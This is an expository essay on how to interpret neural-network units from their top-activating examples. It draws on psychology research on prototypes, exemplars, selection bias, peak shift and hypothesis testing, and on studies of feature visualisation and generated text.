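Smith and Minda used larger categories and followed people's answers as they learned. In their first experiment, 32 students sorted 14 nonsense words, such as "gafuzi", into two categories of seven, with feedback after each answer. For half the students, each category contained a prototype, five words that differed from it by one letter, and an exception that shared five of its six letters with the other category's prototype. The rest learned categories without exceptions. Smith and Minda then fitted both models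 to each student's answers in successive blocks of 56 trials. They measured error as the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and observed proportions for the 14 words, so lower numbers mean a better fit.

| Experiment and categories | Stage | Prototype model's error | Exemplar model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (392 trials), with exceptions | Early | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| First (392 trials), with exceptions | Late | 0.52 | 0.41 |
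| First (392 trials), without exceptions | Early | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| First (392 trials), without exceptions | Late | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Second (560 trials), with exceptions | Early | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Second (560 trials), with exceptions | Late | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Second (560 trials), without exceptions | Late | 0.43 | 0.20 |

The late differences were statistically significant in the second experiment but not in the first. Because the prototype model's early advantage was small, Smith and Minda simulated learners who used only prototypes, and the model's advantage was about as small for them. They concluded that people begin with prototypes and come to rely on remembered members as they practise. With smaller and less distinct categories, the exemplar model was better even early in learning.

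Nosofsky and Zaki replied in 2002 that an exemplar model could produce the early pattern too. Their model used response scaling, which raises each category's summed similarity to a power before comparing categories. This makes the model's answers more or less decisive without changing the examples it stores. The better fit of a simple prototype model is therefore weak evidence that people store prototypes.

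The dispute continued in 2024, when Devraj, Griffiths and Zhang published an experiment with similar nonsense words. Each word appeared frequently at first and then less and less often. The exemplar model's advantage shrank as the gaps between appearances grew, but increased over time when all words stayed equally common. The researchers inferred that people turn to prototypes when remembering particular words stops being useful.

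Hutchinson and colleagues found that these changes came mostly from the exceptions. Both models predict that people will classify words near a prototype correctly, but a prototype model cannot get both those words and the exceptions right, so the exemplar model gains whenever people improve on the exceptions. Devraj and colleagues had already found that the exemplar model's advantage disappeared when they removed the exceptions. Hutchinson and colleagues also simulated learners who used only remembered members and forgot them at a constant rate, and these learners reproduced the pattern in both conditions. A mixture of prototypes and exemplars fitted the real answers about equally well, so the data do not show which account is right.

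Words near the centre barely distinguish two theories that disagree about the rest of the category, which is discouraging for anyone who can see only central members. The problem also arises beyond nonsense words. *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* reports that the fits of prototype and exemplar models tend to rise and fall together, partly because both improve as people learn the task.

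Other recent results favour prototypes. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, researchers trained people to remember particular combinations of animals and scenes, and expected them to rely on those memories when they classified new cases. But the prototype model fit 41 of the 71 participants best, and the exemplar model fit 14 best. Nearly all the others seemed to be guessing. The answer probably depends on the categories, the training and the person.

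### Photographs instead of nonsense words

Experimenters can control every member of an artificial category that a person sees, but such categories have few dimensions. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, tested both models on 10,000 small photographs from ten categories, including birds, cats, ships and trucks. Their 2,570 participants made 511,400 judgements, or about 50 per photograph. People agreed on most photographs but disagreed about a substantial minority, so the models had some borderline cases to predict.

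The models represent each photograph as a position in a space of features. Nobody can measure people's mental representations directly, so Battleday and colleagues tried five sets of features as substitutes, ranging from raw pixels to the final-layer activations of two image-recognition networks. The choice of features affected the fit much more than the choice between prototypes and exemplars. Features from the two recognition networks predicted people's answers well, while the other three sets predicted them poorly.

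With each set of features, the better prototype models performed about as well as the exemplar model. The best prototype model was 2% ahead on one measure, how often a model correctly predicted people's second most common answer. The researchers' earlier preprint, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks* (2019), reported that prototype models did better than exemplar models, but the published paper concluded only that the two were comparable.

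Simulations provide a possible explanation for why exemplar models did better in laboratory experiments but not on photographs. In a space with few dimensions, categories can interlock in ways that a simple boundary cannot separate, and an exemplar model does better once it has enough examples. With many dimensions, there are many more ways to separate the categories, so simple boundaries can do just as well.

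Battleday and colleagues acknowledge that prototype models should be expected to do well with the two recognition networks' features, because training had shaped those features so that simple boundaries would separate these very categories. They reply that the models were also comparable on raw pixels, which involved no such training. But neither model fitted human behavior well there, so that comparison is weaker evidence.

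The result also doesn't mean that a few central photographs would have been enough, because each prototype was the average of all the members of its category. The successful prototype models also adjusted how much variation to allow on each feature, based on people's judgements, and the most flexible version did this separately for every category. The best models improved on the simplest version, which used only the averages and treated every feature alike.

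### Are typical members better evidence about the rest?

People often treat typical members as good evidence about a category. For example, people who learn that sparrows have an unfamiliar property think geese are more likely to have it than people who learn the same about penguins. Morgan and Johansen (2021), in *Premise typicality as feature inference decision-making in perceptual categories*, asked whether typicality itself causes this effect or whether typical members are just similar to more things.

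The experiment used drawings of two categories of six rocket ships. Each category had one highly typical and one atypical ship, each with a visible internal part, such as a straight or a curved pipe. Participants then guessed which part another ship contained. When that ship was more similar to the typical one, they tended to choose the typical ship's part. When it shared three features with each, they showed no preference, and a statistical test supported the absence of an effect.

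These were small, artificial categories, so the result may not apply to birds. It suggests that a typical member is a good guide to the members it resembles but not an especially good guide to the rest. If a category has an outlying group, a few examples from that group may reveal more about the category than many additional examples from the centre.

### What each model would predict of a unit

None of these experiments tested whether units work like human categories. Battleday and colleagues used networks to describe photographs, and they wanted to explain human judgements. But the models suggest two patterns that researchers could look for in a unit's activations.

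If a unit's activation behaves like similarity to one prototype, it should have a single peak and decline steadily in every direction away from that peak, perhaps faster in some directions than in others. Inputs that activate the unit moderately would then look like weaker versions of the top-activating examples.

If activation behaves like summed similarity to many members of a category, it can be high in several separate regions, with little activity between them, and some regions can be stronger than others. Suppose ten members are close together and one is far away, and near neighbours have a similarity of about 1. The activation would be about 10 in the crowded region and about 1 at the distant member. All the top-activating examples could then come from the crowded region, even though the distant member also belongs to the category.

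The two predictions overlap, because an exemplar model also produces a single peak when all the members are close together. Finding one peak would therefore not rule out an exemplar model. Finding several would count against a single prototype, though it could also mean that the unit responds to more than one concept. The formulas also describe a choice between categories, but a unit outputs one number with no competing category, so researchers would have to decide what to contrast it with before comparing its boundary with a human one.

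People who read lists of examples may also assume that a category has a single peak before they have any evidence for it. *Distributional Expectations and the Induction of Category Structure* (Flannagan, Fried and Holyoak, 1986) found that people learned a category more slowly when its members formed several clusters than when they followed a normal distribution. Early in learning, people responded to the clustered categories as if they had only one peak. The participants later saw members of the other clusters, but a researcher who looks only at a unit's top-activating examples might never see them.

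## What can be inferred from examples selected for being extreme?

Prototype and exemplar models predict different patterns of decline in a unit's activation away from its peak. Whichever model is right, top-activating examples have one limit that results from sorting examples by activation alone.

Suppose a researcher keeps the $k$ inputs with the highest activations, and the lowest of these activations is $\tau$. The unit's activations on all other inputs in the search corpus could change in any way that keeps them below $\tau$, and the researcher would still get the same list, in the same order and with the same activations.

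A list of a unit's top 20 activations shows only that no activation in the rest of the corpus is higher than the 20th. If the 20th is 8, the unit might output 0 on every other passage, 5 on ten thousand of them, or 7.9 on all of them, and the list would be the same. We therefore can't infer from the list the level at which the unit starts to respond or how many inputs it responds to.

A researcher could rule out some of these possibilities by assuming, say, that the activations follow a normal distribution. But the conclusion would then depend on that assumption, and the top 20 examples are of little help in testing it.

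### A unit that responds to two kinds of passage

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 passages, and a unit responds to two kinds of them. Its activations average 6 on the 1,000 passages of kind A and 3 on the 20,000 passages of kind B. Within each kind, the activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The unit outputs zero on all other passages. Kind A might be passages about nuclear weapons and kind B passages about other international conflicts, which is roughly the pattern that *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports for one latent.

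The 20th highest A passage has an activation of about 8.05. A B passage would have to be more than five standard deviations above B's average to exceed that, and the expected number that do is about 0.004. The top 20 are therefore almost certain to be all A, even though B makes up 95% of the passages that activate the unit and 91% of their total activation.

Reading further down the ranking helps only slowly. The top 100 would contain no B passages about 83% of the time, and the list would have to be about 1,800 passages long before B made up half of it. Even if B were ten times as common, the top 20 would contain only about 0.04 B passages on average.

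### Other ways to choose 20 passages

The table shows what a researcher should expect to find in 20 passages chosen in different ways.

| How the researcher chooses | Kind A | Kind B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 highest activations | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| At random from the corpus | 0.02 | 0.4 | 19.6 |
| At random from the passages that activate the unit | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| At random, with a probability proportional to activation | 1.8 | 18.2 | 0 |
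| Four at random from each of five activation levels | 8.3 | 11.7 | 0 |

(The levels are below 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 6, 6 to 8, and above 8, leaving out passages with an activation of zero.)

A random sample of the corpus can show how often the unit responds, but it has to be large, because 20 random passages have a 65% chance of including neither kind. Sampling only from passages that activate the unit shows the range of its responses much better, though 20 of these would still miss kind A 38% of the time. The activation-weighted sample shows which inputs account for most of the unit's total activation.

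Sampling across levels shows how the inputs change as activation falls. B is absent above 8, makes up 5% of the passages between 6 and 8, and makes up 87% of those between 4 and 6. The sample as a whole exaggerates how common A is, but a researcher can correct for this by counting how many passages each level contains. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a similar existing method, which divides a neuron's activation range into five parts and describes each separately.

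Whether such a correction is possible depends on how the selection worked. Brundage, Little and You (2024), in *Selection Neglect and Political Beliefs*, a review of how people form beliefs from unrepresentative samples, write the effect of selection as

$$\tilde{f}(x) \propto f(x)\,p(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is how common a value $x$ is in the population, $p(x)$ is the chance that an observer sees a case with that value, and $\tilde{f}(x)$ is how common the value is among the cases the observer sees. Anyone who knows $p(x)$ can divide by it to recover $f(x)$. In the activation-weighted sample, a passage with an activation of 6 is twice as likely to appear as one with an activation of 3, so the researcher should count it half as much. For top-activating examples, $p(x)$ is 1 at or above $\tau$ and 0 below it. Division by zero is impossible, so no reweighting can recover $f(x)$ below $\tau$.

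Oikarinen and colleagues used this kind of correction to check descriptions of neurons in image models. They wanted to measure how well a neuron's activation correlates with the presence of the described concept across a whole dataset. Paying three people to label every image would have cost about $600 for a single neuron and description. A small random sample would be cheaper, but it might contain no examples of the concept because most concepts are rare.

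They instead favoured images that strongly activated the neuron and that a separate image model rated as likely to contain the concept, then weighted the labels to correct for this selection. This matched the accuracy of random sampling with about a thirtieth as many labels. Selecting by squared activation alone did less well but was still clearly better than random sampling. They also added a small constant to the selection formula so that every image had some chance of being selected, whereas top-activating examples exclude every image below the cutoff.

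Oikarinen and colleagues criticise earlier studies, including the one by Bau and colleagues, for asking raters only whether a description matched the strongest activations. In the example above, raters would give "kind A" a perfect score.

### Why a few examples can seem to prove a narrow concept

A person who sees some examples of a concept has to guess how far it extends. Suppose the examples are random draws from the concept. If the concept covers $|h|$ passages, each has a $1/|h|$ chance of being drawn, so the probability of a particular series of $n$ examples is

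$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

as long as they all belong to the concept, and zero otherwise. The examples therefore favour the narrowest concept that fits them all, and they favour it more strongly as their number grows. Psychologists call this the size principle. If a friend names ten films she has enjoyed and all ten are westerns, she probably likes westerns in particular. Someone who liked all films equally could have named the same ten, but it would be quite a coincidence.

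One hypothesis is that the unit responds only to kind A, which has 1,000 passages. Another is that it responds to both A and B, which together have 21,000. If 20 passages drawn at random from the unit's concept were all A, that result would favour the narrow hypothesis by a factor of $21^{20}$, or about $3 \times 10^{26}$.

But top-activating examples are not random draws. If the unit responds only to A, the top 20 will all be A. If it also responds to B as described above, they will still all be A more than 99% of the time. The list therefore favours the narrow hypothesis by a factor of less than 1.01, which is almost no evidence. Someone who treated the 20 passages as random examples would nevertheless be almost certain that the unit ignores B. Reading the top 50 would make them even more certain, although those would also all be A about 97% of the time under the broad hypothesis.

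The list is strong evidence against some broad hypotheses. If B passages activated the unit as strongly as A passages, about 19 of the top 20 would be B. We can therefore conclude that A passages activate the unit more strongly than B passages, but not that only A passages activate it.

### Do people allow for selection?

People can take selection into account. In *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments in which everyone saw the same kind of examples but heard different explanations of how the examples had been selected.

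In the first experiment, 100 students saw 20 small birds from an island, all with an invented property called plaxium blood. Half the students learned that scientists had the time and resources to sample only small birds. The others learned that the scientists had sampled only animals that passed a screening test for plaxium. The students then estimated how many of ten animals of other types, such as owls and mice, would have plaxium blood. Those who heard about the screening test gave lower estimates. This makes sense, because owls with plaxium blood could have passed the test, so their absence from the sample suggests that they don't have it. If the scientists only looked at small birds, the absence of owls is uninformative.

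Some students in each group also saw five other animals that lacked plaxium blood. This greatly lowered the estimates in the group that thought the scientists had only looked at small birds. There was no clear evidence of a change in the screening group, who could already have inferred that other animals lacked the property.

In the second experiment, 225 people saw small rocks from an imaginary planet, all containing plaxium. Some were told that the robot's claw could hold only small rocks, and others that the robot had used a plaxium-sensitive camera to choose them. After two rocks, the explanation made no clear difference. After six and twelve, people told about the camera were considerably less willing than those told about the claw to believe that large rocks contained plaxium. This is roughly what the size principle predicts, since more examples should make a narrow concept more convincing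 when they were selected for the property itself.

People found it harder to combine the selection rule with information about how common each kind of rock was. If large rocks are rare, their absence from a sample is weaker evidence that they lack plaxium. The third experiment, with 789 participants, found no clear sign that people took this into account when one kind of rock outnumbered the other by 6 to 1. They did take it into account in the fourth experiment, where the ratio was about 25 to 1 and a picture showed the two kinds side by side.

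Someone reading top-activating examples is in a similar position to the people who heard about the camera. They know that each passage is listed because it activates the unit. But only the passages that activate it most strongly could be listed, so a kind of passage missing from the list may still activate the unit less strongly. Readers may conclude that missing kinds don't activate it at all, which would be reasonable if every passage that activates the unit could have appeared. Hayes and colleagues mention selection by a cut-off value as a different problem, which they leave for future work.

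Knowing how examples were selected may not be enough to correct for the selection. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people five companies, each with one of its founders. One group saw only founders who had graduated from college, and another saw only founders of the same companies who had dropped out. Participants then bet on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout was more likely to have founded a billion-dollar company. The analysis included only the 1,317 people who had correctly answered questions about the task, including how the examples had been selected. Of those who saw graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who saw dropouts and 47% of those who saw no examples.

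Brundage and colleagues also conclude that people struggle to adjust for biased samples, even in controlled experiments. *Biased Judgment in Censored Environments* reports experiments in which people relied too heavily on samples distorted by a cut-off. But in *Censor Detection*, participants filled in missing data when a sample was sparse or its distribution had an unexpected shape. A reader shown twenty passages on the same topic may get neither cue.

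Variety among the examples can also be misleading. People usually generalise a property further when the examples that share it are diverse. Hayes, Navarro and colleagues found in *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* (2019) that this depends on people assuming that somebody helpful chose the examples. A search for high activations does not choose examples to illustrate the range of a concept. In the example above, the top 20 would leave out B even if the A passages were very varied.

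None of these participants were interpreting a neural network, and researchers who do so may be more careful. But these results are a reason to doubt that a warning about selection would be enough.

### Testing a description only on cases that fit it

A researcher can test a description by finding new passages that fit it and checking whether they activate the unit. Klayman and Ha (1987) call this a positive test in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. It can show that the description is too broad, but not that it is too narrow.

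Their main example is a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule, and had them work out the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers. Someone who guessed "increasing by 2" might try 6, 8, 10 and learn that it fits. Every set that increases by 2 would fit, because the actual rule was any three increasing numbers. Only a set that broke their guessed rule but fit Wason's, such as 2, 4, 7, could reveal the mistake.

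The description "Kind A" has the same fault. New A passages will keep activating the unit. Testing passages that don't fit the description could expose the error, but only 2% of those passages are B, so the researcher would have to test about 50 to expect one exception.

Klayman and Ha nevertheless defend positive testing in many situations. Let $p(t)$ be the proportion of all cases that are real targets and $p(h)$ the proportion that fit the hypothesis. Let $z^+$ be the chance that a case that fits the hypothesis is not a target, and $z^-$ the chance that a case that doesn't fit is one. Then

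$$z^+ = 1 - \frac{p(t)}{p(h)} + z^-\,\frac{1-p(h)}{p(h)}$$

If the hypothesis covers about the right number of cases, $p(h)$ is close to $p(t)$ and the formula simplifies to

$$z^+ \approx z^-\,\frac{1-p(t)}{p(t)}$$

The unit in the example responds to 2.1% of passages, so the fraction is about 47. If a description of this unit covered the right number of passages but included some wrong ones, a positive test would be about 47 times as likely to expose the error as a test on a passage that doesn't fit the description.

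This defence doesn't work for "kind A" because the description covers only 0.1% of the corpus, while the unit responds to 2.1%. The top 20 examples don't show this mismatch, but comparing the two percentages would. The search already records how many passages activate the unit, so the researcher only needs to estimate how many fit the description.

Klayman and Ha also discuss tests that check whether known targets fit the hypothesis. For a unit, this means taking passages that activate it and checking whether they fit the description. If the researcher drew these passages at random, 95% of them would contradict "kind A". Reading the top-activating examples is a version of this test that uses the passages least likely to contradict the description.

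If only activations above 5 counted, 35% of the remaining passages would still be B, so dismissing weak activations as noise would not fully justify the description here. Weak activations may be noise in some units, in which case the B passages that produce them are not cases of the unit's concept, but that needs evidence of its own.

### What top examples are good for

Top-activating examples show that certain inputs are sufficient to activate a unit strongly, but not that every input of the same kind is. The unit could output zero on the other 980 A passages without changing the top 20. Positive tests, which try the unit on more A passages, are a good way to check this. If 10% of A passages failed to activate the unit, a researcher who tried 50 at random would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing all 50 activate it.

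The list can also be evidence about what makes very high activations more likely. Lifchits and colleagues point out that a sample of only successes can be informative if it is representative of successes and we know how common the feature is in the whole population. Kind A makes up all of the top 20 but only 0.1% of the corpus, so an A passage is 1,000 times as likely to be in the top 20 as a passage chosen at random. That is strong evidence that kind A is associated with very high activation, even though 98% of A passages are not in the top 20.

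Top examples are also a good source of hypotheses, especially about rare inputs. A random sample of 1,000 passages would contain only about one A passage, which a researcher could easily overlook among about 20 B passages. The top 20 make kind A obvious. The researcher could then read another 20 passages, drawn at random from all those that activate the unit, and would probably find that few, if any, are A passages.

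## Is the strongest input typical of the concept or an exaggeration of it?

Comparing top-activating examples to typical members of a human category is a problem because top-activating examples are by definition extremes. A typical member is usually near the middle of its category and shares many attributes with other members.

The ten tallest dogs in a city would probably be mostly Great Danes, so they would be a poor guide to what dogs usually look like. We can't tell from a unit's top-activating examples alone whether its activation works like height, in which case the examples exaggerate the concept, or like similarity to an average dog, in which case they are typical.

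### Categories whose best examples are extreme

People don't always consider the average member of a category the most typical. *Ad Hoc Categories* (Barsalou, 2026) reviews research on categories that people construct to achieve a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet or things to save from a house fire. The second category includes children, pets and family heirlooms, which otherwise have little in common.

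People rate some members of goal-based categories, such as foods to eat on a diet, as better examples than others, just as they do with birds or furniture. When Barsalou studied such categories in 1985, he found that closeness to an ideal predicted the ratings, while family resemblance did not. An ideal is a feature that would make a member serve the goal as well as possible, even if few or no members have it. For diet foods, the ideal is zero calories. Members also become more typical the more often people use them for the goal.

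Ideals affect ordinary categories too. People's ratings of how typical a vegetable is depend partly on how nutritious it is and partly on its family resemblance to other vegetables. The ideals for trees differ between cultural groups.

The best examples of a human category can be extremes, which makes them more like top-activating examples. For diet foods, they might be lettuce, cucumber and celery. Someone who saw only those could work out that the category has something to do with low calories, but they couldn't tell whether lentil soup belongs to it, and they would have a strange idea of what people on a diet eat.

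### Peak shift

Learning to tell two similar things apart can also push the strongest response towards an extreme, an effect psychologists call peak shift. An animal rewarded for responding to a light of one colour usually responds most to that colour and less to others the more they differ from it. If the training also includes a similar colour that brings no reward, the strongest response often moves past the rewarded colour, away from the unrewarded one.

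A common explanation is that similar stimuli have many elements in common. Those elements are present both when the animal gets a reward and when it doesn't, so they become weak signals. The best signals are elements that the rewarded stimulus activates much more than its rival does. In a simplified version, similarity to the rewarded stimulus adds to the response and similarity to the rival subtracts from it. If the rewarded stimulus is at 2 on some scale and the rival is at 0, the response to a stimulus at $x$ is

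$$R(x) = e^{-(x-2)^2/2s^2} - e^{-x^2/2s^2}$$

where $s$ sets how widely similarity spreads. With $s = 2$, the response is 0.39 at the rewarded stimulus and reaches its maximum of 0.56 at about 3.1. It then declines, because stimuli far from both have little similarity to either. With $s = 1$, the two stimuli overlap less and the peak moves only to 2.2.

People rarely show peak shift in simple tasks. They tend to find a rule about how the two categories differ, such as "the left one is darker", and the rule is easiest to apply to the most extreme cases. Their accuracy therefore keeps rising towards the ends of the scale.

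Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, compared the two patterns and also asked people about typicality. In their study, 279 students learned to tell apart artworks by two imaginary artists. Each artwork had nine coloured circles on a black background. One artist's circles might be slightly bluer and larger on average, and the other's slightly greener and smaller. The students got a hint to pay attention to either colour or size, then sorted 120 artworks with feedback.

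The test gave no feedback. It included artworks like those from training and others that were more extreme in either colour or size, at four increasing levels. Students chose an artist for each artwork, then rated how typical it was of that artist's collection. One group could apply a rule about the hinted property on every test trial, while the other could easily do so on only half. Lee and Livesey analysed the 184 students (95 in the first group and 89 in the second) who had noticed the difference during training, remembered their hint and scored above 55% late in training.

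As the artworks became more extreme, students in the group that could use its rule throughout became more accurate but rated the artworks as less typical. The fall in typicality ratings was clear in the two groups combined (p < 0.001) and steeper in this group.

The other group's accuracy peaked just beyond the training artworks and then declined, as in peak shift, but the decline narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.037, against a corrected threshold of 0.033). The decline was clearer in a later analysis, which Lee and Livesey had not planned, of trials that followed one where the rule was hard to use (p = 0.025). The evidence for peak shift is therefore weaker than the evidence that accuracy and typicality can diverge.

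The instructions may have contributed to this divergence by telling students that they might know the right artist even when an artwork was unlike the earlier ones. Still, the result shows that an item can be easy to categorise because it is an exaggeration. The students could give separate answers about category and typicality, but a unit outputs only one number, which could track either.

### A unit that separates two categories

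A very simple unit shows how exaggeration can arise. Suppose its activation is

$$r = w \cdot x + b$$

where $x$ describes the input, $w$ is a set of weights and $b$ is a constant. To begin with, let $x$ be a single number. Members of category A have an average of 2 on this scale, and members of category B have an average of 0. Both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and they are equally common.

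If training fits the unit to separate A from B as well as logistic regression can, then $w = 2$ and $b = -2$. The activation is then the natural logarithm of the odds that an input belongs to A. It is 0 at the boundary, where $x = 1$, reaches 2 for an average member of A, and keeps rising beyond that. The table compares the activation with the peak-shift formula, using $s = 2$.

| Position $x$ | Frequency among members of A, relative to the average position | Peak-shift response | Activation of the linear unit |
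|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | −0.39 | −2 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 8 |
| 6 | 0.0003 | 0.12 | 10 |

In a search corpus with 10,000 members of each category, the unit's top ten examples would almost certainly all be members of A, but their average position would be about 5.3, more than three standard deviations above the average member of A. The top examples are exaggerations of A because the unit ranks inputs by how unlikely they are to be B.

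The direction of the exaggeration depends on the rival category. If B had an average of 4 instead of 0, the same training would give $r = -2x + 6$, and the top ten would have an average position of about −1.3. Category A would be the same in both cases, but the two top-ten lists would exaggerate it in opposite directions.

Suppose that inputs also vary in a second, unrelated property that does not differ between A and B. The unit's weight on this property would be zero, so the top ten would look ordinary in that respect. Comparing them with average members of A would therefore show which property drives the unit. Exaggerated examples can be useful in this way even though they are unrepresentative.

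Real units are more complicated, but some have nearly this form. A sparse autoencoder latent typically takes a weighted sum of the network's activations, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero. However, the network's activations can't take arbitrary values, and a latent isn't trained to tell two labelled categories apart. Researchers would need to check whether its strongest inputs are more extreme than ordinary cases.

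*A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties* (2018) measured how such a network responds to faces with increasingly exaggerated features. Training on rotating synthetic faces made one type of unit respond much more to caricatures, but made another type respond less to them than before training. This suggests that a preference for caricatures is not universal, although the results are averages over many units and don't show what any particular unit responds to.

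### Images made to maximise a unit

Researchers can exaggerate the concept further by creating an input instead of searching for one. They usually start with an image of random noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, and adjust all the pixels slightly to increase the activation. After hundreds of these steps, the image may activate the unit far more than any photograph does. The result tends to look like noise, so researchers add rules that favour more natural-looking images.

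*Probing the Probes* (2025) made images for directions that represent concepts such as boat, cat and horse, and reported "exaggerated features highly related to the target concepts". But an image can produce a strong response without being a good example of the concept. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), an image optimised for a model of brain activity activated the model's version of a face-selective brain area about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. This figure is rough because the comparison used only one photograph. The paper also warns that the model is not necessarily treating the image as a face in any everyday sense.

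The network may also process a synthetic image differently from a photograph, even when both strongly activate the same unit. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) examined units in an image network's last layer, where each unit stands for a known class, such as crocodiles. It compared how the preceding layers responded to photographs of a class and to synthetic images made for the same class. Through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, the two sets of responses were about as different as responses to photographs of unrelated classes, and they became more similar only in the later layers. So even if a synthetic image looks like a crocodile and strongly activates the crocodile unit, it may not show how the network recognises real crocodiles.

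Geirhos and colleagues also asked when one can predict a unit's activation on new inputs from the inputs that maximise and minimise it, together with the activation at each. Among the types of function they considered, exact prediction could be guaranteed only for constant functions and linear functions of a single input.

We can see why with two inputs, each between 0 and 1. One unit might compute $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and another $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$. Both units reach their maximum of 1 when both inputs are 1, and their minimum of 0 when both inputs are 0. But if the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the first unit outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0.1. Similarly, an image that maximises a unit could contain every property that raises its activation, at full strength, without showing which ones matter most.

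Their strongest natural examples would make the same two units easier to tell apart. If both properties vary independently and by similar amounts, the first unit's top examples would tend to be much more extreme in the first property than in the second. The search corpus might not contain an input with both properties at their limits.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a compromise. They generate images so that the chance of producing an image $x$ is

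$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is how common the image is among natural images, $s(x)$ is the unit's activation and $\beta$ sets how strongly to favour high activations. If $\beta$ is 0, the method produces ordinary images. As $\beta$ increases, the images activate the unit more. In the earlier example with the linear unit, a $\beta$ of 0.5 would move the average member of A from 2 to 3.

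Zhou and colleagues prove that, among all distributions with a given average activation, this formula gives the one closest to the distribution of natural images, by a standard measure. They also argue that a strict cut-off, as in a search for top examples, tends to select inputs that barely pass it, so a small change in the cut-off can replace many of them. Their method still exaggerates the concept, but researchers can choose how much.

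### Do synthetic images help people predict activations?

One argument for synthetic images is that photographs show many features at once. Dog eyes almost always appear with dog faces, so dog photographs can't easily show whether a unit responds to the eyes or the whole face. An image optimised for the unit might contain only the features it responds to.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether such images help people. Their first experiment had ten participants and used an image network called Inception V1. Participants saw reference images from both ends of a channel's activation range and predicted which of two new photographs would activate it more, a task that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel later used too. They were right 92% of the time when the reference images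 were photographs, 82% when they were synthetic, and little more often than by guessing when there were none. They were also faster and more confident with photographs than with synthetic images.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, found a similar advantage for photographs. Experts did no better than other people, so lack of experience with synthetic images does not seem to explain the difference.

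Two things limit what the 92% shows. The new photographs were themselves extreme cases, as in the later study, and people can do well on this kind of task by elimination. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task on two other networks but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, which should have been nearly useless. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for the other, probably because they could see from the weakly activating references what to avoid.

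Elimination can't explain all of photographs' advantage, though. When Borowski and colleagues showed participants only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, they were right 73% of the time with a photograph and about 65% with a synthetic image.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, then tested more directly whether synthetic images isolate what causes a unit to activate. They took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each, with a square covering a different part of the image in each copy. One square reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. If synthetic images show what drives a unit, seeing them should make it easier to tell which square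 covers something important.

The study's 323 participants, recruited online, were right 60% of the time without reference images, 67% or 68% with synthetic ones, and 66% or 67% with photographs or the other kinds of reference image. Always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered would have scored about 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the online participants.

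All the reference images therefore helped a little, and synthetic images had no clear advantage. The squares were all the same size and shape, so the test might have missed a more precise understanding. But a person who can't tell which large part of an image matters hasn't learned much about what causes the activation. The two studies suggest that synthetic images exaggerate the concept but don't isolate the cause any better than photographs do, at least for people looking at this network.

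### Text written to activate a latent

Text is harder to optimise in the same way because words can't change by small amounts. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to write the text. The model receives a direction in the activations of another language model, Qwen3.6-27B, and is rewarded for writing a short text whose activations in Qwen point in nearly the same direction.

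They tested it on 512 sparse autoencoder latents that were not in its training data, generating eight texts for each. At least one of the eight activated the latent for 89% of the latents, and for 31% the best one activated it more than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens. The texts were reasonably fluent, so a strong response did not require gibberish. But for more than two-thirds of the latents, the corpus contained something stronger, so not all the generated texts are exaggerations in the sense of exceeding every natural example.

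In one test, the generated texts showed what a direction represents much better than corpus examples did. For each of 334 directions with known concepts, a language model was given eight texts and had to choose the right concept from ten. It chose correctly 95.8% of the time with generated texts and 61.4% with corpus passages. The strongest passages in a corpus may activate a direction only weakly, or may be about something else.

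The generated texts were less useful for identifying other passages that activate a latent. The researchers had one model describe the 512 latents, working separately from generated texts and from corpus examples. Another model then used the descriptions to judge whether new passages would activate the latents. It identified only 38% of the activating passages using descriptions based on generated texts, compared with 71% using descriptions based on corpus examples. The descriptions based on generated texts were better for excluding passages that did not activate the latent, and the researchers call them "specific but narrow".

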